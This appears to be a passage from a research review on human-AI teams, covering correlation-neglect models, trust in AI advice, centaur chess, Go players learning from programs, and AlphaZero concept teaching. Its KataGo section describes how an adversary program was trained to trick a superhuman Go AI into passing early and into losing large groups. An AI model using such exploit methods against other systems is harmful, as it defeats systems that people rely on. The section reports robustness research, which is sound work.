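| AI precision a | Overlap λ | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Ideal combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.184 | 0.179 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.216 | 0.199 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.111 | 0.124 | 0.111 |

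In the first row, the agent does better with the AI than either does alone, so there is complementarity. In the second row, the AI is just as precise, but the agent already has nine tenths of its clues and would do better not to look at it. Even the ideal combination is hardly better than the agent alone, because the AI adds so little. In the third row, the AI is much stronger, and the agent makes its estimate worse.

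A weak AI helps if the overlap λ is below one half. Adding a small amount of independent advice lowers her loss by roughly a/(p + h)², while the overlap raises it by 2λa/(p + h)², so the two effects cancel at λ = 0.5. Above that, the AI helps her only if its precision exceeds (p + h)(2λ − 1). For λ = 0.9 this threshold is 4, which is also the precision at which the AI alone matches her, so no AI gives complementarity at this overlap.

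### Why the model predicts automation

If the overlap stays at one half while the AI improves, the agent with the AI does better than the AI alone until the AI's precision reaches about 6.2. After that, the AI alone does better. At a precision of 8, the AI has all of her clues (λa = h), so even an ideal combination can only match it. Between 6.2 and 8, she still has some clues that the AI lacks, but she can't use them without double-counting the clues they share, because she gives her inspection full weight even though more than three quarters of what she learned from it is already in the AI's estimate.

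Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is eventually unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. The second condition is essential because someone who learned to allow for the overlap would never do worse than the AI alone. She could always give her own information less weight. The players in the inventory game saw the actual demand after every order, which is the kind of feedback people could learn this from.

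The prediction also depends on the overlap staying above zero as the AI improves. Amin and colleagues show that the overlap stays roughly constant if the AI picks up more clues at random from a fixed pool. But a new kind of scanner would enlarge the pool, and a doctor who spent less time on scans and more on talking to patients would change her share of the pool.

### How people weigh advice

Radiologists are an obvious group to test because they and the AI often look at the same image. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal and colleagues compared radiologists' X-ray readings with and without AI predictions, using an expert panel's diagnoses as the truth. Amin and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that people do neglect correlation. They say the predictions made diagnoses worse in some circumstances because the radiologists combined them imperfectly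 with their own information.

Much of the same team then tried to measure the mistake directly in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). They adapted the model to right-or-wrong answers and added a number for trust, which scales the weight a person gives to the AI's evidence, with 1 meaning full weight. They applied the model to ChatBench, an existing experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker answered alone, then saw the response of either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and could change their answer.

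The AI's help raised accuracy from 61% to 82% across 2,199 pairs of answers. But the workers' trust in the AI was estimated at 0.285, meaning they gave its advice only a little over a quarter of the weight it deserved. Advice that should have made an undecided worker (50% sure) 90% sure would have made her only about 65% sure. The workers still gained a lot because many of them knew so little that even heavily discounted advice outweighed their own guess.

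| | Worker with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 88.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 79.5% | 78.7% |

With GPT-4o, the team was clearly worse than the AI alone. With Llama, the difference was too small to tell apart from chance. When workers disagreed with GPT-4o, they took its answer 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose the answer more likely to be right, based on the worker's stated confidence and the model's record on each question. The rule chose GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone.

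The same kind of rule did 1.4 points worse than the real workers when the AI was Llama. Kong and colleagues think this is because workers could read Llama's answers and spot bad reasoning, while the rule used only two numbers. This is good evidence that people can contribute something such models leave out, though their contribution seems to matter most when the AI is weak.

These results are stronger evidence about trust than about correlation neglect, because the estimated overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, which left little shared evidence to count twice. The overlap was about 0.20 in mathematics and close to zero in moral reasoning. Kong and colleagues could rule out that workers ignored the overlap completely, but they could not determine how well workers allowed for it. A radiologist looking at the same scan as the AI could have far more overlap with it, and crowd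 workers' answers to exam questions are weak evidence of how she would handle that.

### Too much trust and too little

Low trust can protect people from correlation neglect. In Kong and colleagues' model, a weak AI can harm a person who ignores overlap only if the overlap, λ, is above 1 − β/2, where β is her trust in the AI. This threshold is 0.5 with full trust and rises to 0.86 when trust is 0.285, so at that level only the most redundant advice can harm her.

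The protection reduces the team's performance when the AI is strong. With an overlap of 0.1, the AI alone overtakes a fully trusting person once its evidence is about six times as strong as hers. If her trust is 0.285, it overtakes her before its evidence is twice as strong. Telling everyone to trust AI more, or less, will therefore help some teams and harm others.

A single habit can also produce both over-reliance and under-reliance. Suppose a person always gives the AI's evidence 0.285 times the weight of her own, and the AI has half as much evidence as she does. If the overlap is 0.1, the correct relative weight in the model is 0.95, and she will reject much good advice. If the overlap is 0.9, the correct weight is 0.18, and she will be too easily swayed by an AI that mostly repeats what she knows. Averaged over both kinds of cases, she might seem simply to distrust AI.

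Amin and colleagues report that explanations of an AI's answers do not appear to reduce over-reliance, and cite *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), by Bansal and colleagues, among studies suggesting that they may even increase it. One possible reason is that a fluent explanation makes both right and wrong answers more convincing. A person who sees the AI's reasons could notice which of them she had already considered, but explanations usually set out why the AI reached its answer without indicating how much of that is new to her.

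Another approach is to make people think before they rely on the AI, for example by having them commit to an answer before they see its advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos call such measures cognitive forcing functions, and concluded in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that they can reduce over-reliance. Having people answer first also records their independent judgment, which is half of the data that Peng and colleagues say a team needs.

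Having people answer before they see the AI's advice has no obvious benefit for under-reliance, and might make it worse if people become attached to their first answer. The ChatBench workers and the clinicians in the kidney trial both answered first and then gave the AI too little weight. Neither result comes from a comparison with people who saw the advice straight away, so these results don't show that answering first was the cause. But they suggest that a measure designed to reduce over-reliance is the wrong one for a team whose main problem is ignoring good advice.

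### Advice that adds something new

Both correlation-neglect papers recommend training AI to predict what people miss, even if this doesn't make the AI more accurate on its own. *COMPLLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of this. A language model reads a text, such as a radiology report, together with an existing recommendation, such as another model's risk score based on the X-ray. It then lists the findings in the text that the recommendation missed. Training rewards the model only for findings that are in the text and would improve the best possible decision over what the recommendation alone allows, so it gets no reward for an important finding that the score already reflects.

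Guo and colleagues tested the method on risk scores they had built to leave out two signs of heart trouble, fluid in the lungs and fluid around them, so they knew what the model should find. They report that it recovered the missing information, and that its findings improved people's decisions in a controlled study of content moderation. The method fills gaps in a recorded recommendation, so using it to fill gaps in a particular doctor's knowledge would first require a record of her judgements. It also needs true outcomes for the same cases, which are hard to collect in exactly the situations that Byun and Wilder worry about.

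## What happened to human-computer teams in chess?

Since 1998, chess players have competed publicly in teams with engines, programs that evaluate positions and choose moves. In the mid-2000s, the best of these teams beat grandmasters and the strongest engines. By 2017, they had probably lost their lead over the engines. Chess is useful evidence about human-AI teams because every game has a clear result. But the evidence comes from tournaments rather than experiments, and everyone brought their own computers, software and helpers.

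### Kasparov's experiment at León

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later, in León, Spain, he and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov played six games of what he called advanced chess, in which each player had a PC to help him. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls that he no longer had to worry about tactical blunders and could spend his time on strategy. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month before the match, but with computers they drew 3–3. Kasparov concluded that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

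Six games are too few to be sure of that. Both men also had a computer, so the match could not show whether a grandmaster with an engine played better than the engine alone.

### The amateurs who won in 2005

In 2005 the website Playchess hosted the first of eight "freestyle" tournaments, which ran until 2008 and allowed any mix of people, engines and databases. Several grandmasters entered, each with multiple computers. Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire playing as ZackS, won the 2005 event with three ordinary computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that in the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had help from a colleague rated above 2600, by 2.5 points to 1.5.

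Chess ratings predict results. A player rated d points above an opponent should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half. Cramton's rating was 1685 and Stephen's 1381. Playing without a computer against someone rated 2600, Cramton could expect about half a point from a hundred games. (His rating was American and his opponents' were international, so this is only a rough guide.)

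Kasparov concluded from the result that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

One tournament is limited evidence for Kasparov's conclusion about process. ZackS won one game of the final and drew the other three, and in an earlier match they reached a position they later described as probably lost. Kasparov also inferred from the victory itself that their process was better. Nobody tested this by giving their methods to other players or having them use different methods.

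Kasparov's evidence about strong computers is weaker still. He described Hydra, a chess supercomputer that examined about 150 million positions a second, as no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Hydra's two entries failed to reach the quarter-finals, but this was partly because of mistakes by its operators and errors in the program. Later the same month, Hydra beat Michael Adams, then seventh in the world, by 5.5 to 0.5.

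Krakowski, Luger and Raisch offer better support for part of the claim. They compared the same people's results in ordinary and freestyle tournaments and found no correspondence, according to *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024). So being good at chess did not make someone good at chess with an engine. This doesn't show that process made the difference, since some players also had faster computers or better opening preparation. The three researchers only speculated that technical skills, such as configuring the engine, might be what mattered.

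### What the teams actually did

Cramton and Stephen described their methods in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). For each move they picked candidates, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or because the engines agreed on them. They then explored different lines separately. When one of them found a strong line, they examined it together and compared the evaluations of two engines, Shredder and Fritz. They claimed to know how each engine evaluated particular kinds of position, and to be able to get past the "horizon effect", in which an engine stops searching just before a decisive move.

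They also prepared a great deal. For the game that decided the final, they chose an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of games on Playchess. He had found their 16th move in a correspondence game, and opening books at the time rated the position as fine for Black. While Dobrov was using up his time, they had more on the clock than at the start. On move 23 almost every engine ranked a quiet pawn move first, but they moved their queen instead, to force Dobrov's queen onto a worse square. A few moves later Fritz still rated Dobrov's position as slightly better, but ZackS won the game.

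The Danish mathematician Dagh Nielsen, who won the fifth tournament in 2007, used only one engine, Rybka, because he thought that knowing one engine's weaknesses well was more useful than consulting a second engine. He ran it on two machines. One searched the best line as deeply as possible, while the other compared two to four alternatives so he could see how many other moves were worth considering. In one game the position looked like a certain draw, but he knew that engines misjudged pawn endings that were many moves away, so he looked for a win and found one. In another he gave up a rook for a bishop, which his opponents at first thought might be a mouse slip. He had prepared the position at home and believed that no engine would have chosen it.

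Both teams had practiced with the same engines for a long time and found out quickly when they were wrong. After hundreds of similar positions, they had at least a rough version of the record of outcomes that Peng and colleagues say a team needs.

More time seems to have helped too. ZackS complained that they could not solve very complex positions with an hour per player plus 15 seconds per move, the tournament's time limit. Correspondence players have days for each move. Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster from Berlin whose rating in ordinary chess never exceeded 2128, used other engines to beat an older version of Hydra in both games of a six-month match. He then drew a third, five-month game against the version that had beaten Adams. Three games are too few to measure how much he added. Still, it is striking that a player of his strength could beat Hydra with help, since no unaided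 person ever beat it at the board.

### When the engines caught up

| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2005 | First freestyle tournament | ZackS wins; Hydra's entries score 3.5 and 4 out of 8 |
| April 2006 | Second freestyle tournament | Hydra wins by a full point |
| June 2006 | Third freestyle tournament | Vasik Rajlich, Rybka's programmer, wins; Hydra ties for fifth |
| July 2009 | Online game | The Italian player Eros Riccio, with engines, beats Rybka running on 55 computers |
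| 2017 | Ultimate Challenge | An engine, Zor, wins; the best human-engine team comes third |

Shoresh and Loewenstein write that human-engine teams consistently won the tournaments of 2005 to 2008, but the engine Hydra won the second. The rules allowed Hydra's operators to help it, so that may not have been a win for an engine alone.

The advantage of having a person on the team therefore seems to have disappeared between 2009 and 2017. In 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen was among those who found it hard to see any major advantage left, but Kasparov still said in 2017 that a team with the right operator could beat the best computers. One tournament, the Ultimate Challenge, does not prove him wrong. An entry without a human player also still contains human work. In 2007, for example, one entrant let an engine play the early rounds of the fifth tournament on its own, but with a very strong opening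 book that he had compiled.

A team can do worse than its engine, even though the person can always play the engine's move, because it is hard to know when to overrule it. Suppose the person's move is better than the engine's in one position out of a thousand, and she can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is in such a position. Over a thousand positions, she will overrule the engine correctly about once and wrongly about ten times. She would do better never to overrule it, but then she would contribute nothing.

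### Draws hide what people add

Correspondence chess should be the best place to look for a remaining human contribution, since players are allowed to use engines and have plenty of time. But as engines improved, most games between well-equipped players began to end in draws, and by 2015 Nickel was writing about the "draw problem". The draws may only mean that both sides play too well to lose, though people often take them as proof that the person no longer matters.

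Suppose an engine playing alone loses 20% of its games against a human-engine team, and the team loses only 10% because the person prevents half of the mistakes that would have lost the game. The team then averages 0.55 points per game, and about 120 games are enough to distinguish that from an even match with reasonable confidence. Now suppose the engine improves until it loses only 1% of the games, and the person still prevents half of the losing mistakes, so the team loses 0.5%. The team now averages 0.5025 points, and it would take about 2,400 games to detect the difference, which is more than anyone will ever play at the pace of Nickel's match. The person is as good at catching the engine's mistakes as before, but the engine makes far fewer of them.

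A run of draws cannot distinguish this person from one who copies every engine move. A better test would start games from positions where one side is already in trouble, because small improvements would decide more of those games. Researchers could also record each time the person overrules the engine and have a much stronger engine judge the move later. But the distinction hardly matters to a team that only cares about results in normal games, because preventing half of 1% is worth very little.

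### A simulated team

Shoresh and Loewenstein got around the scarcity of games by simulating the human player. They paired Maia, an engine trained to predict human moves, with Leela, an open-source relative of the self-taught program AlphaZero. Their version of Maia imitated players rated 1900, and neither engine searched ahead. The pair played 1,000 games against a third engine, Stockfish. The team played any move that Maia and Leela agreed on, and when they disagreed, a "manager" program, which this report calls a router, picked one of their two moves.

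In the first experiment the members were about equally strong. Maia alone scored 0.400 per game and Leela 0.352.

| Manager | Team's score |
|---|---|
| Strong engine, shallow search | 0.478 |
| Strong engine, best result at any depth | 0.501 |
| Network trained on the team's results | 0.544 |
| Approximate oracle | 0.799 |

All of these managers produced complementarity. Surprisingly, making the expert manager much stronger barely helped. At its deepest setting it would have scored 0.942 by playing the games itself, but it evaluated each suggestion as if it, rather than Maia and Leela, would play the moves that followed. The trained network did better without seeing the suggested moves. It had learned from game results which member to trust in which kind of position, which resembles what Nielsen said about knowing one's engine. Analysis of the network suggested that it had also learned some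 chess, such as paying more attention to pieces under attack, so a manager who knows nothing about the game might not be able to do the same.

Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia fixed and replaced Leela with successively stronger versions. The expert and the trained manager both still beat Leela alone at the first step, but neither did at the next two. The oracle still found large gains at those steps, and the researchers conclude that a much weaker member can still contribute a few very valuable moves, but that these are hard to find.

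That conclusion probably gives the weaker member too much credit. The oracle picked moves by playing out both continuations against a copy of the actual opponent and seeing which ended better. It would therefore gain something from almost any second suggestion, including some that were good only against that opponent. The failure of the realistic managers is more informative, and it matches what happened in freestyle chess as the engines pulled ahead. However, the experiment included no people, and real centaurs could do more than choose between two moves.

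### The cyborg-period argument

*Cyborg Periods*, a 2023 essay from the ACS research group, generalises from chess to argue that a field can pass through three periods. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI. In the cyborg period, teams of people and AI outperform either alone. In the AI period, AI alone does as well as the team, and the human contribution is negligible or harmful. The essay placed chess and Go in the AI period, visual art, programming and trading in the cyborg period, and research on AI alignment in the human period. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, similarly describes the history of centaur chess as a shift in how people and computers complement each other, rather than as a success or a failure.

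It is hard to say when one period ends, since a person who copies the engine never makes the team worse. A comment under the essay therefore defines the periods by cost. Imagine a budget of $1,000 for a project:

- In the human period, it is best to spend all of it on people.
- In the cyborg period, it is best to spend some on each, and this would remain true even if the price of either changed tenfold.
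- In the AI period, it is best to spend all of it on AI, and moving a dollar to people would make the result worse.

The person now has to be worth more than the computing power that the same money would buy. A reader objected that the evidence for calling people obsolete in chess was thin. The reply was a guess along the same lines, that buying more hardware could make up for whatever the best human players still add. That is plausible, but nobody in the discussion had data on it. The definition also requires deciding which costs to count. If the programmer and the author of the opening book are part of the team, chess is still in the cyborg period.

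People remained useful as partners to chess engines for some time after they had stopped being serious opponents. Collins's *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking* quotes Kasparov's later description of the contest between people and machines as a tiny dot on the timeline. He was referring only to matches against machines, which by his own account lost their interest after 2004, when computers became too strong. Five years later, Riccio, working with engines, was still beating a 55-computer cluster.

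Other fields may not follow the same path. The essay acknowledges that some will never enter an AI period and that others will skip the cyborg period or pass through it very quickly. The comment on costs adds that transitions may be less sharp outside games, and that even a very capable AI needs people to say what they want. Chess has a fixed goal, and the engine has all the information about the position that the person has. A doctor can ask the patient another question and get information the AI doesn't have, which could delay the automation that Amin and colleagues predict. Engines can also play millions of practice games, each with a definite result, whereas a company that chooses a strategy sees only one outcome, years later.

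The essay argues that cyborg periods matter because people will probably make many of the decisions that determine how AI turns out while human-AI teams are at their most powerful. It recommends practising now by learning an AI's strengths and weaknesses, designing ways to divide the work and modifying AI systems to suit teams. ZackS and Nielsen did the first two of these. Cramton and Stephen could not do the third because they had to use their engines unmodified.

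### Engines built to be partners

Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues tried the third in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024). They built engines to play alongside a much weaker partner, a version of Maia that imitates players in roughly the bottom fifth of an online chess site. These teams played two kinds of game against a team of Leela and the same weak Maia. In tag team, a coin toss before each move decides whether the strong or the weak member plays it, and they may not consult. In hand and brain, a variant popular with human players, the strong member names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak member decides which one to move and where.

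Three designs beat Leela's team in both games. The best tag-team engine looked two moves ahead, considered every combination of who might play those moves, and chose the move with the best average prospects. Its team scored 66%. The best hand-and-brain engine searched ahead assuming that everyone would play like Maia, and its team scored 60%. But in ordinary chess against Leela, the best tag-team engine scored 14% and the best hand-and-brain engine scored less than 1%.

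The tag-team games show how a weaker engine can make a stronger team. The weaker engine's moves reduced its team's chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points each, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But its weak partner lost only 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner. The weaker engine left its partner positions that were easier to play, while Leela's partner often couldn't follow up Leela's better moves.

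Besides helping its partner, the engine set traps for the weak player on the other side, which has no equivalent when a doctor and a model diagnose a patient. In hand and brain, the traps seem to have mattered more than the help. The winning engine's choices of piece made its partner play slightly worse than that partner would have alone, but they led the opponents to make more errors. So it would be wrong to attribute the win to the engine being easier for its partner to understand.

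The engines also had to be designed for the partner they played with. When models of 23 individual players replaced the generic Maia, the look-ahead engine's median score in tag team was 53%, and it clearly won with 18 of them. Engines designed for Maia lost when the weak partner was instead a restricted version of Stockfish, which was about as strong as Maia but played in a very different style. All the weak partners were programs, so a person might not find these engines any easier to play with than Leela.

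## What do players learn from machines stronger than themselves?

Professional Go players began making better moves soon after programs overtook them, which shows how much people can learn from a machine that is better than they are. The players study with programs at home but may not use one during a match, unlike the freestyle chess teams that consulted engines on every move. A Go professional and a program are not, strictly speaking, a human-AI team, because the person plays the match alone.

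In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, competing for territory and capturing each other's stones by surrounding them. Before 2016, Go programs played at amateur level. In March of that year AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Players could not use AlphaGo itself, but in February 2017 an update based on similar methods made the free program Leela stronger than any professional, and other programs soon followed.

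For any position, such a program shows a few good moves, the chance of winning after each, and the moves likely to come next. It doesn't give reasons. Shin Jin-seo, ranked first in the world in 2020, said in an interview that players used to replay their games together and discuss which move had been the mistake. He said the programs had made this almost meaningless.

### Seventy years of professional moves

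The longest record of the change comes from Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*. They analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, KataGo, a program far stronger than any person, chose its own move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after each of the two. The quality of the player's move, in percentage points, is

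100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move).

If the Go program KataGo's move gives a 54% chance of winning and the player's gives 51%, the player's move scores 97 for quality, which is 100 minus the difference. After allowing for differences between players, Shin and colleagues found that move quality changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply.

They measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in the archive. The index is 60 minus the number of that move, so a game whose first new sequence comes at move 10 scores 50. The index tends to fall over time, since every new game adds sequences that later players can no longer be the first to play, but it jumped after 2016.

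Shin and colleagues then compared the quality of these novel moves with the quality of all other moves. The table gives their estimates relative to ordinary moves before AI.

| | Before superhuman AI | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 | +1.11 |

Moves that departed from known play used to be about 0.6 percentage points worse than ordinary moves. Afterwards they were about 0.1 points worse. Players were experimenting earlier, and their experiments had become much better.

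The paper's title makes a stronger claim, that AI can improve decisions *by* increasing novelty. But only one move per game counts as novel, so nearly all of the average improvement must have come from the other moves. Perhaps experimenting early in the game led to positions that players handled better, but the data don't show that, and Shin and colleagues leave the question of whether novelty caused the improvement to future research.

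### Who improved, and in which part of the game

AlphaGo's victory may have inspired players to work harder, whether or not they had a program to learn from. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) therefore examines play before and after February 2017, around when professionals gained access to Leela. It uses a successor, Leela Zero, to evaluate the first 30 moves of 24,973 major games from 2015 to 2019. Before the release, a professional's move lowered the chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best move. Afterwards the loss was about 0.76 percentage points smaller, a reduction of roughly 30%. The number of moves that lowered the chance of winning by at least ten percentage points fell by a third, and players chose the program's first suggestion more often.

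There was no control group, because any professional could download the program. Choi and colleagues instead compared players who probably used it more with players who probably used it less:

- Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones, and the two groups had followed the same trend before the release.
- Players in China and South Korea improved more than those in Japan, where professionals were slower to take up the programs.
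- Crazy Stone, a program released in 2015 that was much weaker than professionals, had no visible effect.

Without the programs, it is harder to explain why both gaps opened when they did than to explain either gap alone. Young players might have improved faster than older ones for other reasons, and so might the Chinese and Koreans compared with the Japanese. The comparisons probably understate the effect of the programs, since the older players and the Japanese had access to them too.

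A more serious worry is that a program scores the moves, so players could raise their scores by copying the moves it rates highly without playing any better. But the younger group also won more, taking 58.5% of its games against older players after the release, compared with 53.1% before. After Choi and colleagues allowed for other differences, the gain was 2.4 percentage points. Better opening moves accounted for only about a fifth of that gain, but they do seem to help players win.

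Strong Go players learned almost as much as weak ones. The weakest fifth of performances improved by up to 49% and the best tenth by up to 45%. Choi and colleagues contrast this with Gaessler and Piezunka's study of chess computers sold from 1977 onwards, which found that these machines helped only players weaker than the computer. By 2017, every human Go player was weaker than the best Go programs.

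The improvement was concentrated in the opening. Over the first 30 moves, younger players gained 0.203 points per move more than older ones, but over the first 180 moves the average was only 0.050. This implies an extra gain of about

(180 × 0.050 − 30 × 0.203) / 150 ≈ 0.02

points per move after the thirtieth, a tenth of the gain in the opening. Choi and colleagues think the reason is uncertainty, because an almost empty board offers the most choices and is the hardest to judge, so advice is worth most there. There is a less flattering explanation. Openings are also the part of the game that repeats, so a player can look up the answers at home and remember them.

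### Did they understand more or remember more?

Shin and colleagues tested whether memorisation explained the improvement. They removed the moves that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of professional moves, and the remaining moves still improved after 2016. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose. By move 21, 99% of games have already followed a new sequence of moves, so players could not have memorised the whole position. Replies also improved when the opponent had just departed from KataGo's choices, where a memorised sequence would have run out.

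They checked novelty in a similar way. A player who copies a new idea from a program would count as the first to play it, because the archive contains only human games. So they added 600,000 moves from games a program played against itself, dated just before the change. If players had mostly been copying, many of their moves would no longer have counted as novel, but the results hardly changed.

These tests rule out the simplest explanation, that professionals were reciting long sequences from memory. They are less effective at ruling out memory of single moves or local patterns. A player can remember the program's second choice, or a move that a different program recommended, and neither would match KataGo's first choice. A position can also be new as a whole but contain a familiar corner, so a player who has memorised how to play that corner will play well at move 25 without having understood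 anything new.

The distinction may matter less than it seems, since much of what an expert knows is which patterns are good and when to use them. But a record of moves can't show whether a player understands an idea well enough to use it in an unfamiliar position. Testing that requires teaching the idea with one set of positions and then testing the player on another.

### Teaching chess grandmasters new ideas

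In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched DeepMind's self-taught program AlphaZero for chess concepts that people don't have. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) had shown that the program's network contains many concepts human players use, even though it never saw a human game.

When AlphaZero considers a position, it searches through possible continuations and settles on the one it rates highest. At each step t of a continuation, the network's internal activity is a long list of numbers, z_t. Schut and colleagues compared the chosen line (+) with a worse one (−) and looked for a list of weights, v, such that

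v·z_t⁺ > v·z_t⁻

at every step, with as few non-zero weights as possible. Such a v picks out something that is present throughout the good plan and weaker or missing in the bad one. They called it a concept. It has no name or description, but one can find other positions in which the same v separates the good line from the bad, and use them as puzzles.

Schut and colleagues used two filters to discard useless concepts, which together removed more than 98% of the candidates. The first kept a concept only if another program could learn it. They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in these puzzles, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second filter kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games reconstructed it better than patterns from human games did, which removed 27% of the remainder.

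In one surviving example, the natural move is to develop a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero, playing White, first puts the bishop on a different square, where it provokes a pawn into attacking it, and then retreats it to the central square. The pawn's advance weakens the defences around the enemy king. A few moves later, AlphaZero gives up its queen for a bishop and a knight, which is normally a terrible exchange. Here it leaves White better, but White would be lost if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster who saw this puzzle chose the natural move.

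The four participants were current or former world champions. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
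|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four players improved, and the share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%, but almost half of the gain came from one player. After the teaching, scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If the teaching made no difference and each of the ten scores that changed was equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would rise about 5% of the time.

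Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. There were eight rises, three ties and two falls, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, and the usual calculation gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still larger than one would expect from chance, but the evidence against luck is much weaker than the reported error suggests.

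Even a solid gain would not prove that the players had learned the concepts. After seeing a dozen solutions in which the natural move was wrong, a grandmaster may simply start looking for unnatural moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they argue that players at this level search for hidden ideas anyway. A control group would help to settle the question, for example if some players were taught with difficult AlphaZero positions unrelated to the concepts in the final test. The researchers ran this kind of control on the weaker program, which learned considerably less from random positions than from relevant puzzles. They had too few grandmasters to do the same with the human players, and they describe the human results as a proof of concept.

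### The blind spot in KataGo

Professionals treat the programs as the final authority on which move is best, and in normal games they are right to. But *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to beat KataGo nearly every time.

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones. It could look up how KataGo's network would respond to any position, which let it search for moves that KataGo would answer badly. The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo played with little or no search, and Wang and colleagues blocked it with a rule about when KataGo may pass. They then trained a new adversary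 against KataGo with that rule in place.

The new adversary exploits a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it, and KataGo doesn't defend the ring until it is too late. At 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but it lost 95.7% of its games against this adversary. At ten million steps per move, it still lost 72%.

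The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Its trick is simple enough for people to copy. Experts who had studied the trick used it to beat KataGo and other top programs consistently, without a computer's help.

Wang and colleagues report that versions of KataGo trained on games against the attack still had the same underlying weakness. KataGo had already played an enormous number of games against itself, but neither side in those games was trying to build this trap, so it had little chance to learn the defence.

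Amateurs get some Go positions right that a program far stronger than any professional gets wrong. These positions hardly ever come up in ordinary games, so adding an amateur to KataGo would not improve its average result, but they come up constantly against an opponent who is looking for them. Consulting a second program may not help, because the attack also worked, without retraining, on other strong Go programs. Steyvers and colleagues similarly found that two networks' judgements of distorted photographs were much more alike than a network's and a person's.

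The blind spot for large rings of stones probably has little effect on the studies of professional play, because they use KataGo or Leela Zero to judge opening moves, well before such rings form. It matters more when people are meant to check a machine's work. Go professionals now choose the program's top-ranked move more often than they used to, and as their judgement grows more like the program's, they may be less likely to notice its mistakes.

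## What do people and generative models each contribute to art?

People who make pictures with a generative model mostly supply the idea and choose among the results, while the model does the drawing. Artists who started using these models published more work and earned more approval per view, but their pictures became more alike. These results are harder to measure than the quality of moves in Go, because no program can calculate how far a picture falls short of the best possible one. Researchers instead count favourites, ask raters for scores or calculate how different a work is from earlier ones.

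### Making a picture with a model

Suppose an illustrator wants a picture of a lighthouse keeper's kitchen for a book cover, and describes it in a prompt. The model starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by the prompt, until a picture remains. Different noise gives a different picture, so she asks for a batch of eight and picks the one with the best light. The window looks wrong, so she marks it and has the model redraw only that area, a technique called inpainting. Then she rewrites the prompt, or uses the picture as the starting point for another batch, until she is satisfied.

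A person making a picture with a generative model decides what to depict, how to word the prompt, which candidate to keep, which part to redo and when to stop. The model fills in whatever the person leaves open, such as the grain of a table or the angle of chairs, using patterns from the pictures it was trained on.

The wording of a prompt can change the picture a lot. *Art in an age of artificial intelligence* gives the example of asking the program DALL-E for "a Surreal Impressionist Landscape", then adding that it should evoke awe, then giving the longer prompt to two other programs. The pictures took a few minutes, and an artist could use them as drafts. But people often find it hard to put what they like into words. *FABRIC* (2023) describes a method that instead uses the user's reactions to earlier pictures to steer the next batch towards the ones she liked and away from the ones she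 didn't.

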